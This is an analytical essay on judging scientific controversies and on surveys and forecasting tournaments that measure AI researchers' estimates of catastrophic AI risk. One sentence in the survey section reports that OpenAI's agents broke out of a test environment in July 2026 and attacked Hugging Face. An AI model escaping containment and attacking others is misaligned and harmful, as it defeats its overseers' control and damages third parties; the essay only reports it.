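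Weinel applies his criteria only to technical questions, such as whether AZT is safe enough for a particular use. Mbeki could have said that he preferred to spend the money elsewhere or did not want to depend on foreign drug companies, and South Africans could have debated those reasons. Instead he presented his decision as a response to scientific doubt. Weinel assumes that mothers passed HIV to about 70,000 babies a year and that a national AZT programme would have halved that number. On those assumptions, three years of delay led to 105,000 avoidable infections.

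### How the tobacco industry manufactured doubt

A counterfeit controversy need not involve deceit. Weber seems to have believed his calculations, and Weinel declined in 2008 to guess at Mbeki's motives. Tobacco companies, by contrast, planned to create doubt. *Controversy Over Uncertainty* (Ceccarelli, 2010) quotes a 1969 document from one of them, Brown & Williamson: "Doubt is our product". Its author recommended doubt as the best way to compete with the facts in the public's mind and as a way to establish a controversy.

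Tobacco companies could sustain doubt about the harms of smoking without proving that cigarettes were safe. According to the epidemiologist David Michaels, whose work Ceccarelli discusses, the scientists they paid exploited the limits of research on human disease. Any single study of smokers leaves something unexplained, so a critic can always ask for another. People who manufacture doubt also quote routine admissions of ignorance out of context, select convenient data and apply tougher standards to studies whose results they dislike. The historian Robert Proctor adds that the tobacco industry treated every attempt to close the question as a sign of dogma, which let companies demand more research indefinitely while appearing open-minded.

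Ceccarelli, who studies rhetoric, thinks this focus on doubt leaves out how promoters of doubt stage a controversy. They exploit the expectation among journalists, courts, legislators and teachers that a fair hearing has two sides. Some use the appearance of debate to delay a policy, as opponents of limits on carbon emissions have done. She calls this an epistemological filibuster. Others use it to bring in a new policy, which she calls a fairplay wedge. For example, supporters of intelligent design, the view that living things show signs of a designer, have asked American schools to "teach the controversy" over evolution.

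Scientists who face these tactics have no easy reply. If they refuse to debate, they look dogmatic and hostile to free speech, but if they agree, the public may infer that the field has two equally strong sides. Pointing to peer review helps little when their opponents have already called it a way of suppressing dissent. In a longer study, *Manufactured scientific controversy*, Ceccarelli compared AIDS dissent, climate scepticism and intelligent design, and found that mainstream scientists' replies were ineffective. Some scientists dismiss their critics arrogantly, which confirms what those critics say about them.

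To show that a controversy was manufactured, scholars usually rely on a leaked plan, such as the tobacco document. Less often they rely on an inconsistency, as with Mbeki, who had argued before he became president that AIDS patients should receive even unproven drugs. Such evidence may surface too late to help an official. Weinel's criteria avoid this problem because they don't refer to motive.

It is less clear that Weinel's criteria would have identified the tobacco dispute as manufactured. He opens his paper with the line about doubt but does not apply his criteria to that dispute. A rich company can meet the first three by hiring qualified scientists and paying for real experiments. The remaining criterion is explicit argument, and independent researchers who publish replies to industry studies may make the argument look open, as Grischuk's reply to Weber did.

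### Which expert should a layperson believe?

An official who decides that a controversy is genuine still does not know which side is right. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this harder question the novice/2-expert problem and asks whether a layperson who cannot become an expert in time can ever be justified in trusting one expert over a rival. Weinel considers Goldman's project too ambitious and does not claim that his own criteria can identify which side is right.

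Goldman examines five sources of evidence:

| Source of evidence | How it could help a novice | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | One expert rebuts every point while the other leaves objections unanswered | A polished speaker can seem better informed than she is |
| Agreement from other experts | Several people have reached the same conclusion | They may all be following one person |
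| Appraisals by other experts, including credentials | People who know the field vouch for someone's competence | The whole field may share a bias |
| Interests and biases | One expert has a reason to distort the truth and the other does not | Both may have such reasons |
| Track records | One expert has often been right before | A novice can seldom find the record |

Interests are often the easiest of these to check. Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. He thinks track records may be the best evidence when a novice can get them. Few people today could work out whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to check an astronomer's prediction.

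Expert agreement is hard for a novice to use as evidence because its weight depends on whether the experts judged independently. Suppose an expert endorses a true claim 80 per cent of the time and a false one 40 per cent of the time. Her endorsement is twice as likely if the claim is true, so a novice who started at even odds should move to 2 to 1, or about 67 per cent. A second expert who is equally reliable and works independently would double the odds to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. But if the second expert endorses whatever the first one does, the novice learns nothing from him and should stay at 67 per cent.

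Goldman derives this from the probability calculus. Write *X* and *Y* for the two experts' endorsements and *H* for the claim. The novice should multiply her odds by

P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not-*H*) × P(*Y* | *X* and *H*) / P(*Y* | *X* and not-*H*).

The second fraction equals 1 whenever the second expert is as likely to follow the first when she is wrong as when she is right. Someone who follows her 60 per cent of the time in either case adds no evidence, unlike a colleague who examined her reasons and could have caught a mistake. For this reason, Goldman would not advise a novice to believe creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists.

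In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea but thinks Goldman's argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. One reason for doubt is that people choose whom to follow. If they tend to choose well, a novice can learn something about an expert from the size of the expert's following, even when the followers have checked nothing themselves.

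### Who decides who is an expert?

Weinel's second criterion depends largely on social networks, and the members of a network can decide whom to admit. Someone with a sound objection may fail the criterion because the experts will not talk to her. Alfred Wegener was a meteorologist, and a strict official in the 1920s might have ruled that he was not qualified to start a controversy about continental drift, even though geologists were already arguing with him. Weinel could answer that Wegener had done serious constitutive work and had learned a good deal of geology. But then the work is the main evidence of his expertise, and it is not obvious what a separate test of the originator adds.

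Weinel restated his scheme in a 2019 book chapter. In *Expertise in Political Contexts*, a sympathetic account, the legal scholar Caudill (2020) reports that Weinel kept the strict rule but swapped the last two criteria, so that an official asks whether experts still disagree before asking what work supports the claim. In a note to the chapter, Weinel conceded that a scientific community and its consensus form together. If researchers in the mid-1980s had concluded that lifestyle caused AIDS, different people would now count as AIDS experts.

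Whether a controversy looks live can also depend on whose views are counted. *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a 2015 Pew Research Center comparison of the views of "the public" and "scientists" on 13 prominent issues. Pew's scientists were members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which is open to every discipline, so on any one issue most of them were probably not specialists. Choosing a narrower community also has risks, as the ecologists' late objections to genetically modified organisms showed.

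Collins and his colleague Robert Evans, whose work Weinel builds on, would have social scientists do part of the assessment. They argue that the strength of a consensus is a fact about a group of people, and that people who study science know how to investigate such facts. This is reasonable, and it would have helped with Weber, because an interviewer could have quickly learned what the journals did not record. But sociologists still have to choose whom to interview. Some philosophers raise a similar objection to Goldman's five sources, arguing that a novice would need expertise to apply them well.

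Caudill identifies another limit in the division between technical and political questions that Weinel takes from Collins and Evans. Scientists may disagree about how much evidence of a risk a government should have before it acts, which is partly a question of values. Such a disagreement could fail Weinel's criteria because it is not wholly scientific, but still deserve to be heard.

### Can experts end an argument by ignoring it?

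Under the fourth criterion, specialists can make a controversy counterfeit by no longer answering dissenters. Weinel accepts this for policy purposes because officials have to act on what is known at the time, and he adds that new evidence can reopen a question. But this happens only if specialists respond to the evidence, and a dissenter they ignore cannot make them respond.

Goldman's reasoning about agreement suggests how much weight to give specialists' silence about a claim. If a hundred physicists have each examined the claim and rejected it, their silence is strong evidence against it. But if ninety-nine of them are relying on the hundredth's judgement, an official has little more than one physicist's opinion. It would therefore help to ask when specialists last examined the claim, who did so, and what they found. LIGO's supporters could answer those questions about Weber, but specialists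 who had never examined a claim could not. Weinel's criterion treats the two cases alike.

The strict rule that a controversy must meet all four criteria increases the danger of dismissing someone who is right. Weinel admits that the criteria don't settle how they should be applied, and that some borderline cases will be difficult or impossible to judge. Suppose an official judges each criterion correctly nine times out of ten, and her mistakes are independent. A genuine controversy will pass all four with a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, so she will dismiss roughly a third of genuine controversies. She will accept a counterfeit one that fails exactly one criterion only about 7 per cent of the time.

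Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on which mistake does more harm. In South Africa, taking a counterfeit controversy seriously led to deaths, and Weinel thinks the MMR scare almost certainly increased measles in Britain. *Genuine versus bogus scientific controversies* (2021), a paper on statins that offers six criteria of its own, warns that bogus disputes can also hold back science. Dismissing a genuine controversy does harm too. During the Covid-19 pandemic, some commentators called people who questioned lockdowns, school closures or particular treatments "merchants of doubt", a label familiar from the history of tobacco. Critics of the label reply that some ideas it helped to suppress now look plausible or even correct.

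Weinel's best defence is that his verdicts apply only to science policy. He thought the British government was right to keep the combined MMR vaccine, but he also supported the call in Wakefield's paper for more research into the suspected link. An official can likewise refuse to delay a decision because of a dissenter who fails one of the criteria, while leaving researchers free to test her claims.

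## What do surveys of AI researchers show, and what do they leave out?

One way to start finding out whether specialists still consider a question open is to survey them. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field since 2016. Its Expert Survey on Progress in AI had 352 respondents that year, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the latest wave. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reported the latest results in September 2026.

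### What a respondent sees

For the 2023 wave, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues tried to invite everyone who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. They collected about 21,800 names and found 20,066 email addresses, of which 1,607 did not work. Of the 18,459 people they could reach, 2,778 responded, or 15 per cent. In a pilot, people responded much more often when offered $50, so the team made the same offer to everyone.

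The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Respondents spent about 15 minutes on the survey, and each saw a random selection of the questions. Some were asked about high-level machine intelligence, the team's term for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of this group estimated the years by which such machines would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the probability that the machines would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years.

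Random allocation let the team measure the effect of wording. Two large groups chosen at random should hold much the same views, so a big difference between their answers must come from the questions. The group that named years expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, while the group that gave probabilities expected it within 34.

Nearly all respondents answered two questions about catastrophe. In one, they assumed that high-level machine intelligence would exist and divided 100 per cent among long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other, at the end of the form, was one of three direct questions about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

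### One risk, four wordings

| What 2023 respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean | Share who gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 37.8% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 41.2% to 50% |
| Human inability to control future AI systems causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51.4% |
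| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41.2% to 50% |

For the three direct questions, Grace and colleagues give in their text only the lowest and highest shares of respondents who answered 10 per cent or more, which were 41.2 and 51.4 per cent. The higher share must belong to the question about control, the only one with a median of 10 per cent. The other two had medians of 5 per cent, so fewer than half the respondents can have answered 10 or more.

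Answers to the general question (the table's second row) varied widely. Half the respondents gave 5 per cent or less, and at least a quarter gave 19 per cent or more. A minority of high answers pulled the mean well above the median, as in the opening example of ten experts.

The question about control had the highest answers. Human extinction caused by a failure to control AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, but the mean answer to the control question was 3.2 percentage points higher. Given the sizes of the two groups and the spread of their answers, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred times. The smaller 2022 survey had a similar gap, with means of 15.7 and 20.5 per cent.

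Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the two group averages were inconsistent. A bettor offered odds based on both averages could have guaranteed a profit (a Dutch book). One possible reason for the inconsistency is that the question about control briefly describes how the catastrophe happens, and people often find an outcome more believable when they can picture its cause.

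The question about long-run outcomes had the opposite problem. Its mean was the lowest of the four, even though respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence exists, which should raise the estimate if such machines are the main danger. Respondents had to divide 100 points among several outcomes, and perhaps few wanted to assign many to the worst. The means for the four wordings ranged from 9 to 19.4 per cent, although the respondents came from the same pool and answered in the same two weeks.

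Grace's team had tested its questions by asking people to say aloud what they thought each one meant. This probably removed the worst confusions, but it could not ensure that everyone understood "disempowerment" the same way. One respondent might think of people living in comfort under machine rule, and another of people in camps. Differences in how people understood the wording therefore probably explain some of the gap between 1 per cent and 50 per cent, as they did on the second panel.

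### The wave of December 2024

The most recent survey answers date from December 2024, about 21 months before AI Impacts published them. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, gives the method and main results. The survey team wrote to 19,874 addresses for people who had published in 2023 at the same six venues and received 2,052 responses (10 per cent). It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

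On the general question, the median was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across all three direct questions, the mean answer from 1,489 people was 18.2 per cent. Of these people, 51 per cent put the risk at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more. SMARTmania's Czech report, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, gives the same median and number of answers and rounds the mean to 18 per cent.

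The median on the general question doubled in a year, but opinion may have moved much less. People asked for a probability tend to choose round numbers. Suppose that of 100 respondents, 51 answer 5 per cent and 49 answer 10. The median is 5. If two people then switch from 5 to 10, the median becomes 10, while the mean rises by a tenth of a point. In the actual survey, the mean rose by about two points, from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. Some of that could reflect a change in who replied, since the response rate fell by a third.

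Expected dates also moved. In 2023 the combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2047, and in 2024 by 2042. When the organisers asked instead about the automation of every occupation, the 2024 date was 2098, 56 years later. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. The organisers say they don't know why the dates are so far apart.

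Finding out what researchers think today would require a new survey, because these respondents had seen none of the systems that companies released in 2025 and 2026. They also answered a year and a half before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. SMARTmania notes that this event intensified the public argument about risk.

The organisers think the sample also underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. These researchers are among the people who work most closely with the newest systems.

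### Who answers and who declines

The 2023 results drew criticism, including from Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The most common objection is self-selection. When Grace posted a summary online, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a reader replied that many AI researchers do not seem very worried about the risks. Those researchers might not have opened the survey and would probably have answered it differently.

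In October 2025 Grace responded to this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, first defending the response rate. A 2003 analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26 per cent but suggested that a survey with over 20,000 invitations should expect about 10 per cent. A larger survey of AI researchers in 2025, by O'Donovan and colleagues, got 4 per cent. The 2023 rate was respectable by comparison, but the sample could still be biased.

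She also argues, more relevantly, that the invitation gave researchers little reason to expect questions about extinction, and that few left when they reached them. About 15 per cent of people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but extinction first came up on the third page. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 per cent reached the end. If the subject put people off, more of them should have left at that point.

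Grace concedes that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part, but she thinks there are too few of them to affect the results much. Only 10.3 per cent of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. When her team looked only at people who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or disempowerment was still 5 per cent.

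That is good evidence that safety campaigners did not produce the headline figure. It also suggests that the figure does not depend on much reflection, since the median answer among researchers who cannot remember ever thinking about the question is the same as the median for the whole sample. Many respondents are therefore like the members of the first panel, who filled in a form between meetings.

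Some researchers refuse to take part because of their opinions. Grace knows of a few, and a very small informal poll suggested that they might be 10 per cent of non-respondents. She considers this unlikely and says that it would make little difference anyway. A rough calculation supports the second point. In 2023 there were 15,681 non-respondents, so about 1,570 would have been objectors. If all of them had answered zero and everyone else resembled the respondents, the median for all 18,459 people would have been at about the 45th percentile of the actual answers, which was still 5 per cent.

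The calculation depends on everyone else resembling the respondents, which nobody can check directly. It is possible, though, to ask how much a bias would matter. In 2024, 51 per cent of respondents gave 10 per cent or more. Suppose researchers with such views were twice as likely to respond as their colleagues. If *x* is their true share of the people invited, then

2*x* / (2*x* + 1 − *x*) = 0.51,

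which makes *x* about 34 per cent. The median would no longer be 10, but a third of the researchers would still put the risk at 10 per cent or more. A bias of that size would spoil the headline number without reducing the worried researchers to a fringe.

AI Impacts found that response rates differed between groups. In 2023, women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate, and they expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia took part at 84 per cent of the average rate and gave higher risk estimates than others. Correcting for their underrepresentation would raise the overall estimates, so not every bias in the sample inflates them.

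### Expertise in AI and skill at forecasting

Even a perfect sample would not show whether AI researchers can predict what AI will do to humanity, and Grace and colleagues do not claim that they can. The respondents know about AI, but the team knows of no special forecasting skill among them, and experts in other subjects have often forecast badly. The team also treats the large effects of question wording as evidence against the accuracy of the answers. They cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the question was asked. People who had first seen the odds of other unlikely events gave much lower estimates.

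Grace has two replies to critics who say that nobody has a technical basis for such predictions. The first is that people have often assumed no one working in AI worries about extinction, and the survey shows they are wrong. This seems right, since asking researchers can test a claim about what they think, whether or not their opinions are accurate. Her second reply is that governments have to guess about the future whenever they decide whether to regulate a technology, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. That may be true, but it leaves open how much weight a median of 10 per cent deserves. Grace treats the figures as rough estimates and would usually prefer further analysis to acting on the exact numbers.

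Asking for a probability also limits what researchers can express. Some of the 50 Nordic researchers surveyed by the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet refused to give one. They may not have thought about the question, or they may have thought about it and concluded, as Morgan warns can happen, that nobody knows enough to say. A refusal is neither a low nor a high estimate, so a median can't include it.

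In the AI Impacts survey, on average 96 per cent of the people who saw a question answered it, but someone who objects to such estimates on principle is perhaps more likely to ignore the invitation than to skip a question. If a respondent wrote a comment instead of a number, the team removed it unless the meaning was clear. It changed "<20" to 20, for example, which treats someone who thinks the chance is below 20 per cent as having said exactly 20 per cent.

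In a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers cited by Portfolio, only 3 per cent named existential risk when asked, in an open question, for their main concern. The article points out that this does not contradict the AI Impacts figures, because a person can believe there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and still worry more, day to day, about something else. In the 2024 wave, 83 per cent of respondents thought AI's role in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 43 per cent for AI that causes a catastrophe.

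### The same question for different people

Other groups have answered the extinction question, or something close to it:

| Group | Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at six AI venues, October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% | 16.2% |
| Authors at the same venues, December 2024 | The same | 10% | 18.3% |
| 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
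| Audience at a Harvard event, reported in March 2026 | The 2023 question with "unimpeded" added | Between 40% and 60% | 50.5% |

The summit brought together leading figures from the communities that work on existential risk and AI safety. Most of them had presumably chosen that work because they thought the risk was substantial, so a high median is unsurprising. Their question had a deadline of 2100, which should have lowered their answers relative to those of the researchers, whose question had none. The 59 also include only attendees who agreed to let the organisers share their replies.

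The Harvard audience gave still higher estimates before the event began. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) offers several reasons for the gap with the 2023 survey. The audience was self-selected, having chosen to attend an evening on AI and extinction. Respondents picked from ranges such as 40 to 60 per cent instead of writing a number, and AI had progressed for at least two more years. The organisers had also added a note about "unimpeded" development. If respondents took this to mean that nobody would intervene, they were estimating the probability conditional on no intervention, which may account for some of the gap.

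A median describes only the people invited to take part, so these results do not show that any of the groups is wrong. An organiser could report anything from 5 to about 50 per cent by choosing whom to invite. Interviews can be even more selective. In 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit, published videos with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies, one of whom put the chance of human extinction at about a half. According to SMARTmania, the organisers approached people through their own contacts and admit that the sample is not representative.

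*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes a study that asked language models the general question in its exact 2023 wording. The figure in the title matches the median for human researchers in 2024, but this is weak confirmation. Language models learn from published text, which may include reports of earlier surveys, so, like the followers in Goldman's argument, they may add no independent evidence.

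### Slower, faster or stop

In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The source is probably an online survey that the news outlet Cybernews ran between 1 and 9 October 2026. The date and subject fit, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian article about the Cybernews survey, reports that almost 40 per cent wanted development to slow down. Sandle's figure would be consistent with that if more than a tenth wanted it to stop altogether.

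Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI, including papers without peer review. Even a perfectly random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so "more than half" of respondents could be well under half of the field. Just under half of respondents expected AI to have a fairly good or very good long-term effect on humanity, while 29 per cent expected a bad one. The survey also found that 30.4 per cent thought it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, while 7.8 per cent thought it not at all plausible.

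AI Impacts had found a more even division in December 2024. It asked what pace of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one. A year earlier, 38 per cent had chosen faster and 35 per cent slower. The Cybernews result may reflect a sharp turn towards caution after the events of 2026. But Cybernews surveyed a different population and asked only about the most advanced systems, so comparing the two surveys cannot show how much opinion changed.

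The AI Impacts respondents mostly agreed on one policy. In 2023, 70 per cent wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research, and in 2024, 72 per cent did. People can support this research even if they disagree about the size of a risk or whether to slow AI development.

### Three rounds of feedback

In all these surveys, each respondent answers alone. In a Delphi study, the organisers collect anonymous ratings from a panel, show the members how their colleagues reasoned, and let them revise their ratings. The aim is to let experts learn from one another without deferring to whoever is most senior or speaks loudest.

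*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, conducted in late 2025. The panel rated 24 risks from AI, from false information to weapons, and judged that 18 of them had a more than 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business continued as usual. This figure refers to much less severe outcomes than the similar median in the AI Impacts survey. For this panel, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a catastrophe could also mean civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

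After three rounds, the panel still disagreed about which risks mattered most. When the experts named their top three concerns, no risk appeared on more than about 27 per cent of the lists. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, closely followed by the centralisation of power, disinformation, the loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous AI capabilities. The experts gave lower estimates for every risk if governments and companies adopted cost-effective safeguards, but five remained above 10 per cent.

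This kind of feedback offers more than a poll because it shows panellists reasons they had not thought of, but it falls short of the exchange that a controversy requires. In a three-round study, one expert might explain in the first round why she fears AI-designed weapons. A colleague might object in the second, and she might answer him in the third. That makes three turns, one fewer than Dascal's minimum, and the study ends before the colleague can say whether her answer satisfied him. Most panellists probably engage less than this, since they can change or keep a rating without answering anybody.

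Anonymity protects a junior researcher who disagrees with a famous one, but it also prevents them from following up with each other and outsiders from knowing who held which view. If ratings move closer together between rounds, some members may have found a colleague's argument convincing, while others may have moved towards the middle to avoid standing out. Only the explanations members gave for their revisions could distinguish the two.

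### Whether respondents know the other side's case

The AI Impacts survey also asked some respondents to assess specific arguments. In 2023 one group read a short argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over research and development and make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought the argument had a 41 to 60 per cent chance of being broadly correct. Another group read a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that an advanced AI system will give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. Fifty-four per cent of that group called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field.

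The survey presented Russell's argument but no reply to it, and did not ask whether respondents had a reply of their own, so a respondent could reach either verdict without knowing what the argument's critics have written. The survey did ask how much thought respondents had given to smarter-than-human machines, but someone can spend years reading only one side. Readers therefore cannot tell from the results whether a researcher who answers 1 per cent has worked through the case for danger or has never heard it, or whether one who answers 50 per cent has considered the best reasons for thinking engineers will solve the problem.

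Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents to what extent people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research. About 55 per cent answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". The team suggests that respondents may have been thinking of the general public, but "people" could equally include researchers who publish at the same conferences and put the risk at 50 per cent. The team did not ask which misunderstandings respondents meant, or whether they had pointed them out to anyone who was worried.

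## How do forecasting panels represent disagreement?

AI Impacts paid its respondents regardless of what they answered, and it had no way to reward accurate answers about extinction. The organisers of a forecasting panel try to make answers checkable. They define each outcome in advance, pay more for accurate forecasts, ask panelists to explain their numbers in writing, and collect forecasts from the same people more than once. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has run two such exercises that cover AI: a tournament in 2022 and a monthly panel that began in June 2025.

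### What a panel adds to a survey

If a survey asks whether AI will transform work, two people with opposite expectations can both claim later that they were right. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly panel whose questions are meant to prevent this. The organisers asked, for example, what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, and told panelists how they would determine the answer. Even so, they had to drop a question about AI in schools because so many panelists had misunderstood it.

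Clear questions also let the organisers pay for accuracy. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes on top. To encourage honesty, the prizes have to follow a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster expects to do best by reporting what she believes. One such rule penalises her by the square of the gap between her forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose she thinks an event has a 10 per cent chance. If she reports a probability *q*, her expected penalty is

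0.1 × (1 − *q*)² + 0.9 × *q*².

This comes to 0.09 if she reports 10 per cent, 0.10 if she reports zero, and 0.13 if she exaggerates to 30 per cent.

Prizes can't reward forecasters for correctly predicting human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect them. Forecasts for 2100 have a similar problem, since few of today's panelists will be alive when the outcome is known.

Panelists also spend more time on each question than AI Impacts' respondents, who spent about 15 minutes on their whole survey. The median expert on the panel spent 44 minutes on a monthly survey of five or six questions, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

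### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, or superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2 per cent of a forecasting competition that an American intelligence research agency ran in the 2010s.

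The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams, discussed their forecasts and wrote up the main arguments. In the third stage, the teams exchanged arguments, and in the fourth, participants made their final forecasts. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers designed the process to reward accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

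In this tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of at least 10 per cent of the world's population within five years, as Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explains in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The table shows the median estimates for 2100. The all-cause figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The AI figures come from two secondary accounts, Longterm Wiki and You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which differ slightly on the experts' median for extinction.

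| Outcome by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | about 12% | about 2% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% or 3.9% | 0.38% |

The experts put the probability of catastrophe from any cause about twice as high as the superforecasters did, but they put the probability of extinction caused by AI eight to ten times as high. The estimates for different outcomes are easy to confuse. Later in the interview Karger, apparently speaking from memory, gives 6 and 1 per cent as the estimates for AI extinction, but those figures are for extinction from any cause.

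Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active and despite the prizes for persuading others. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the original hope that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would together produce good predictions that both groups could accept, but the groups did not converge. Some critics suspected that participants had not engaged properly with each other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute followed up in 2023 with a smaller and more intensive study. It reports that the concerned participants put the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 20 per cent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent.

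Two other results suggest that the groups were divided by more than arguments about AI. Participants who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons, as one would expect if people differ in how fragile they think civilisation is in general. The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates for every risk. This need not mean that lower estimates are more accurate, because people often assume that others think as they do, which gives those with typical opinions an advantage at this task.

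### Who was right about the near term?

By mid-2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. On AI, the organisers looked at the probability that each group had given to what actually happened:

| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
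| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In these examples, the experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did, so their forecasts were more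 accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

Across all 38 questions, the experts forecasting in their own fields and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual participants did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend.

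The organisers had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose views on long-range risk deserved more trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The experts were less wrong about AI benchmarks, but this is weak evidence for their views on AI extinction, because it rests on four results and someone can expect rapid progress without expecting disaster. The answers to the next large set of questions will come in 2030.

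### Separating disagreement from uncertainty

In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), 339 experts completed at least one of the first three monthly surveys. They included computer scientists, economists, employees of AI companies and policy specialists. The institute also recruited 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Murphy and colleagues checked for one form of self-selection, by people with ties to effective altruism, a philosophical and social movement in which many people work on risks from AI. People with such ties made up 14 per cent of the experts invited but 28 per cent of those who responded. Giving their answers less weight hardly changed the overall results.

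On many questions, each panelist gives a middle estimate, a lower value that she thinks the outcome has a 25 per cent chance of falling below, and a higher value that she thinks it has a 25 per cent chance of exceeding. The team can therefore measure how much panelists differ and also how unsure each one is, which a survey collecting one number per person would not show.

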